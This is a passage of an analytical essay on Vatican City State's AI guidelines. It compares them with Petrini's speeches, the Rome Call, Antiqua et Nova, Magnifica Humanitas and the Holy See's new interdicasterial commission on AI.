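She started from the Catholic teaching that people realize their humanity through work, whatever the job. On this view, replacing the income of someone who loses a job to a machine would not make up for the whole loss. She then described AI as "more than a tool" and "a transforming force". She had earlier said in New Delhi that AI "remains a tool at the service of the human being". The two remarks may differ only in emphasis, but in the later one she gave more weight to how AI affects people whether or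 not they choose to use it.

She said that automation was creating new opportunities in the labor market "but also new forms of exclusion". She cited a report on health and safety by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor. The ILO found that AI and automation can keep workers away from hazards and prevent injuries, but it also warned of excessive surveillance, more intense work and psychological strain. Petrini raised the economists' distinction between technology that complements workers, making them more productive, and technology that substitutes for them. She argued that which of the two happens depends heavily on institutions' decisions.

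Noam Yuchtman, an economist at the London School of Economics, discussed the same distinction later that morning. He expected AI to complement people with expertise and people whose jobs demand legal, moral or economic accountability. Article 10 gives that kind of accountability to the Governorate's decision-makers but not to its clerks.

Petrini asked governments to regulate, educators to train informed citizens, and everyone to use technology critically and responsibly. She also called for conscientious innovation, but it is unclear from whom. In the Vatican News report, she asks this of governments too, and Zeale, a US news site, repeated that version. Since the sentence otherwise names a different group for each request, "governments" may be a mistake for "companies" here.

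In her reported remarks, Petrini made no specific demand of employers, although she is an employer herself. She did mention the ILO's call for a participatory approach to workplace risks, which would presumably involve consulting workers. Her reported remarks included no forecast of job losses and no policy, such as retraining, for people who lose their jobs. George Osborne of OpenAI, who closed the event, said 18% of jobs were at real risk.

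Petrini said that the course AI takes is "not predetermined" but depends on what the people who build and deploy it choose, value and stand to gain. The Governorate had already ended its write-up of the March seminar with nearly the same sentence. She or an aide probably borrowed it, as is common in officials' speeches. The wording of her speeches is therefore better evidence of the Governorate's position than of her private views.

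### Geneva, July 2026

Petrini's latest known statement on AI is also her most specific. On 8 July 2026 she attended an event in Geneva on Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, according to the Caritas in Veritate Foundation (2026). The next day she spoke at the ITU's ministerial roundtable on AI strategy. In the text, which the Governorate of Vatican City State's *The WSIS Forum 2026 Ministerial Roundtable in Geneva* (2026) reproduces, she asked governments for:

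- rules that make it possible to identify who is accountable for a decision;
- proper regulation of data ownership;
- legal frameworks that guarantee independent oversight and adequate information for users.

She added that prudence and rigorous evaluation "may require a slower pace when adopting AI", and that this would not mean opposing progress. Few governments say this at international meetings on technology. She did not specify which uses of AI should be adopted more slowly or who would decide.

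Her own administration meets these standards unevenly. It does best on accountability, because Article 10 makes a person responsible for every administrative decision. To inform users, the guidelines require the "IA" label on AI-made content and oblige the health service to tell patients about its AI systems, but for most other uses they rely on a general duty of transparency. The administration does worst on independent oversight, because the AI Commission consists of officials Petrini chose from the administration it monitors, and her deputy chairs it. In a larger government, such a committee would not be credible as an independent body. Petrini did not claim that it was independent, but she could fix the problem fairly easily by appointing outsiders or publishing the half-yearly reports.

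### Loss of control and catastrophe

The risks Petrini names are inequality, exclusion from work, surveillance of workers, conflict, and damage to human dignity. She does not discuss people losing control of AI systems, or AI causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, in any of her published texts or in the reports of her keynote. The decree's preamble describes technical progress as a possible "risk to survival", but she has not repeated the phrase. Her references to conflict and "peaceful use" concern what people might do to each other with AI.

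Her colleagues have gone slightly further. Tripoli ended his newsletter article by warning that technology must not become "an uncontrollable force that autonomously decides people's fate", but did not explain how that could happen. Giordano, in the same issue, treated general AI and superintelligence as the same thing and wrote that many scientists doubt it is possible. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (under the name "Neil Bostrom") but did not mention its argument that such a system could escape human control. He also wrote that all existing AI is narrow, meaning good at one specific task, although a few pages later Vetere described ChatGPT as handling "a very broad range of tasks".

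Petrini may regard these dangers as outside her job, which is to run a small administration, and ministerial roundtables leave little time for them. But in her keynote she said that "we have the capacity and responsibility to decide" whether AI brings more justice or more inequality. She argued at length for the responsibility but assumed the capacity, which people worried about loss of control would dispute.

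## How the guidelines relate to the Holy See's teaching on AI

The Holy See has written far more about AI than Vatican City State has, and almost none of it is law. Its best-known texts are:

- the Rome Call for AI Ethics (2020), a set of principles that companies and institutions sign voluntarily;
- *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on AI and human intelligence from two departments of the Curia;
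- *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV's encyclical on AI.

A company that signs the Rome Call and then ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. The note and the encyclical are church teaching, addressed to Catholics everywhere, but no court enforces them. Only the guidelines are enforceable, at least in principle, and they don't cover the Curia.

For example, the Governorate has to put the "IA" label on an AI-made picture in its newsletter, but Vatican News, which belongs to a department of the Curia, could publish the same picture without the label.

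### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Holy See body that studies bioethics, signed the Rome Call on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Italy's innovation ministry was among the first to join. According to Santoro, representatives of the Abu Dhabi Peace Forum and of a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate signed in January 2023. Cisco and the Archbishop of Canterbury signed within a week of each other in April 2024.

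The text has parts on ethics, education and rights, and ends with six principles. Each has some counterpart in the guidelines:

| Rome Call principle | Closest articles | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency: AI systems must be explainable | 3, 5, 6, 7 | The guidelines require clear information and labels, but no explanation of how a system reached its result |
| Inclusion: everyone should be able to benefit | 4(c), 4(d) | The guidelines ban exclusion and inequality, without a duty to spread the benefits |
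| Responsibility: designers and deployers must act responsibly | 3, 10 | Article 10 makes the deciding official solely responsible |
| Impartiality: no creating bias or acting on it | 3, 4(a), 5, 11 | Little difference |
| Reliability: systems must work reliably | 3, 6 | Only health care has a rule on periodic checks |
| Security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect users' privacy | 3, 5, 11, 13 | The guidelines also protect the security of the state, and leave cybersecurity to a later regulation |

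The guidelines match the Rome Call least closely on transparency. The Rome Call says it is essential to consider a "duty of explanation", under which systems would give people information about the logic behind a decision. This would help a rejected job applicant, who has no right to that information under the guidelines. The Rome Call also says people should know whenever they are dealing with a machine, and it singles out facial recognition as needing new regulation. Much of the text is about education, including new curricula for young people and offline services for older people, which would be out of place in rules for a state administration.

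The guidelines protect the Pope's mission and the integrity of the Church, give the Governorate ownership of AI-made content, and set specific rules for courts and museums. The Rome Call could hardly have attracted Microsoft and the Chief Rabbinate if it had included the same protection for the Pope's mission and the Church.

The scholar Marco Ventura, quoted by Santoro, was too generous in describing the Rome Call as a kind of "concordat" with the digital multinationals. A concordat is a treaty between the Holy See and a state that binds both sides, whereas the Rome Call's sponsors only "express their desire to work together".

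### Shared ideas and borrowed wording

Santoro presents the guidelines as putting into practice the Holy See's many interventions on AI. This is loosely true, because Francis had asked for rules of this kind. In March 2023 he warned against entrusting social and economic judgments to algorithms that process data on people's past behavior. He said that such data can carry prejudice and that nobody should use a person's past to deny them the chance to change. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he asked for a binding international treaty on AI. The guidelines' rules on discrimination and human decisions fit the 2023 warning well, though none deals specifically with past behavior.

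But Santoro offers no evidence that the drafters worked from these texts. He writes that the guidelines stand "in direct connection" with Francis's interventions, and uses the same phrase to link the Rome Call with the AI principles of IBM and Google. Both companies first published principles in 2018, two years before the Rome Call, so the phrase can't mean that one text produced the other. Google's list, which Santoro reproduces, includes avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety, accountability to people and privacy. It matches the guidelines about as well as the Rome Call does, and principles this widespread are poor evidence of where the guidelines came from.

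Shared wording is much better evidence, and it points to other sources, including *Laudato Si'*, the only encyclical that the Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State cited. The preamble's first reason, about creativity as a gift of God and the ills that technology has remedied, repeats paragraph 102 of that letter almost word for word in Italian. The guidelines therefore draw on papal teaching, but the passage is about technology in general and comes from a letter on the environment.

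The rules themselves borrow from a bill on AI that Italy's government sent to the Senate in May 2024, seven months before the decree. The bill's provisions on the courts allow nearly the same uses of AI as Article 12 of the guidelines and reserve nearly the same decisions to the magistrate. The bill also contained the duty to inform patients, the "IA" label, and the sentence on sole responsibility that is now in Article 10.

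The drafters almost certainly consulted the Italian bill, although the preamble doesn't cite it. So the provisions that leave decisions to humans, which look like the most Catholic part of the guidelines, came most directly from a secular bill. The drafters may well have chosen them because they suited Catholic teaching. The Holy See could also conceivably have influenced the Italian bill, since an Italian ministry had joined the Rome Call, but that would be very hard to show.

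Nicolás Sans and colleagues go further than Santoro and claim that the decree "explicitly" draws on *Antiqua et Nova*. This cannot be right, because *Antiqua et Nova* is dated 14 January 2025 and came out on 28 January, six weeks after Cardinal Vérgez signed the decree. The decree does not mention the note, and Sans and colleagues cite only the note's opening paragraphs as evidence.

They also make a weaker claim, that the decree's doctrinal origin can be traced to the joint work of the two departments that published *Antiqua et Nova*. This could be true, since the note must have taken months to write and somebody at the Governorate could have seen a draft. But there is no public evidence that anyone did, and the Italian bill accounts for much of the wording, which leaves less for a draft to explain.

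Church teaching could still affect how people apply the guidelines, regardless of what the drafters had read. Nicolás Sans and colleagues argue that the state's legal order treats the Church's doctrinal decisions as an authority for interpreting state law. The state's 2008 law on the sources of law, which the preamble cites, does make canon law the first guide to interpretation. Encyclicals and doctrinal notes aren't canon law in the strict sense, but a Vatican judge deciding what "human dignity" means in Article 3 would very likely consult them.

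### *Antiqua et Nova* and *Magnifica Humanitas*

Two dicasteries (departments of the Curia), one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education, jointly published the note *Antiqua et Nova*. In the Italian text, which the website Portalecce reproduces, they said they would first distinguish human intelligence from AI and then propose some "linee guida" (guidelines) for respecting human dignity. These guidelines are moral advice, but the decree's title also uses the term "linee guida", so the two documents are easy to confuse.

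Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers, and published it ten days later. Detroit Catholic's *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on AI* traces his remarks on AI back to 10 May 2025, two days after his election, when he told the cardinals that he had taken the name Leo mainly because of Leo XIII's response to the first industrial revolution. He added that AI now posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labor.

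An encyclical has more authority than a note from two departments. The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* treats this as the main change between the two documents, with the note laying the ethical groundwork and the encyclical making AI part of papal social teaching. Neither document amended the guidelines, and the Governorate could carry out much more of this teaching through them on some subjects than on others.

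The guidelines could do most to apply the Holy See's teaching on human judgment. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that only a human being is a moral agent, able to answer for a decision. Articles 10 and 12 of the guidelines apply this view in the Governorate's offices and the state's courts.

The guidelines address only some of the Holy See's concerns about AI and work. The dicasteries warned that AI can make workers keep up with machines, take away their skills and subject them to automated surveillance. Article 11 sets no specific limit on monitoring the Governorate's staff and does not deal with replacing them. Petrini could address both through implementing rules. The Holy See's teaching is also meant to protect workers outside the Vatican's jurisdiction, whom the guidelines cannot cover.

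Weapons are almost entirely outside the guidelines. The dicasteries called lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and strike targets without direct human intervention, a cause for grave ethical concern. Francis had asked the G7 leaders to work towards a ban. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo warned that technology detached from ethics will "render decisions about life and death more rapid and impersonal", as quoted in the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Vatican City State has no army, and the Swiss Guard, which protects the Pope, belongs to the Holy See and not to the Governorate. The guidelines apply to the state's police but contain no specific rule on weapons. The Holy See can pursue a ban only through diplomacy, which is outside the Governorate's powers.

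*Antiqua et Nova* also discusses catastrophe, which Petrini leaves out of her speeches. After discussing autonomous weapons, the dicasteries noted that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in technology that could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and said the danger deserved serious attention. This is much more specific than the "risk to survival" in the decree's preamble. The note came later, so it can't explain what the drafters meant by that phrase, but it shows that the concern is part of official teaching.

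The last subject is concentrated power. The dicasteries were troubled that a few powerful companies control the main AI applications and could use them to manipulate people and democratic processes. Leo asked in December 2025 how AI could serve the common good and not just add to the wealth and power of a few. *Laudato Si'* has a similar warning two paragraphs after the passage that the decree copies, but the decree contains no rule based on it. Under the guidelines, the Governorate can set conditions for its own suppliers, and running AI on its own hardware would make it less dependent on them. But such a small customer has very little bargaining power with the largest AI companies and no authority over what they do elsewhere.

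### The interdicasterial commission

The guidelines don't bind the Curia, which now has its own body for AI, an interdicasterial commission. Leo approved the commission on 3 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), the written record of a decision the Pope made in an audience. The Holy See made the decision public on 16 May, the day after Leo signed the encyclical.

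In *Magnifica Humanitas. Il Vaticano e l'algoritmo*, Spadaro (2026) calls the encyclical and the commission together the most significant institutional response to AI by any large religious body, and perhaps the clearest sign yet that the Vatican intends to do more than issue intelligent warnings. Spadaro, a Jesuit, is an official of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, which has a seat on the commission. His claim may hold for the encyclical, but the commission's powers are too modest to support it.

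Those powers amount to coordination. Popes set up such commissions, according to Detroit Catholic, for matters that touch several departments and need "mutual and frequent consultation". The coordinating department has to help the members work together and exchange information on their AI projects, including policies on using AI within the Holy See. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development has this role for the first year, and Cardinal Michael Czerny leads the work. The other members are:

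- the Dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith, for Culture and Education, and for Communication;
- the Pontifical Academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences.

The Governorate takes part in the commission as an observer, along with the Secretariat of State and the Secretariat for the Economy. This is slightly odd, because the commission may write guidelines on AI for the Holy See and the Governorate already has its own. The Governorate would have useful experience to share, including how hard it is to turn general principles into detailed rules. Observers can presumably speak at meetings, but the published description does not define their role.

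The commission first met on 17 June 2026 at Palazzo San Calisto in Rome. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's account, *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), lists representatives of all seven member bodies but no observers. It mentions no one from the Governorate, though someone may have attended. The participants recalled the Rome Call and Francis's 2024 peace message as earlier steps, but the account does not mention the state's guidelines. Czerny spoke about how fast AI is developing, its effect on human dignity, the Church's growing dialogue with technology companies, and the response to the encyclical.

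The participants agreed that the commission should coordinate the Holy See's own thinking about AI and its use of it, and support initiatives elsewhere in the Church. They tentatively suggested that first steps "could include" surveying existing projects, collecting themes from the various bodies, and working on guidelines for using AI within the Holy See. They thought a website might be useful and planned to meet again in mid-July.

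In June 2026, common AI rules for the Curia were only a possibility. The published description of the commission gives it no power to legislate, so its guidelines would bind the Curia only if the Pope or another authority with the power to impose them approved them. They also would not automatically apply to the Governorate, because the state has its own legal order. A Curia office and the Governorate technicians who maintain its network could therefore work under different AI rules, unless the Pope, who has full authority over both bodies, merged the two sets.
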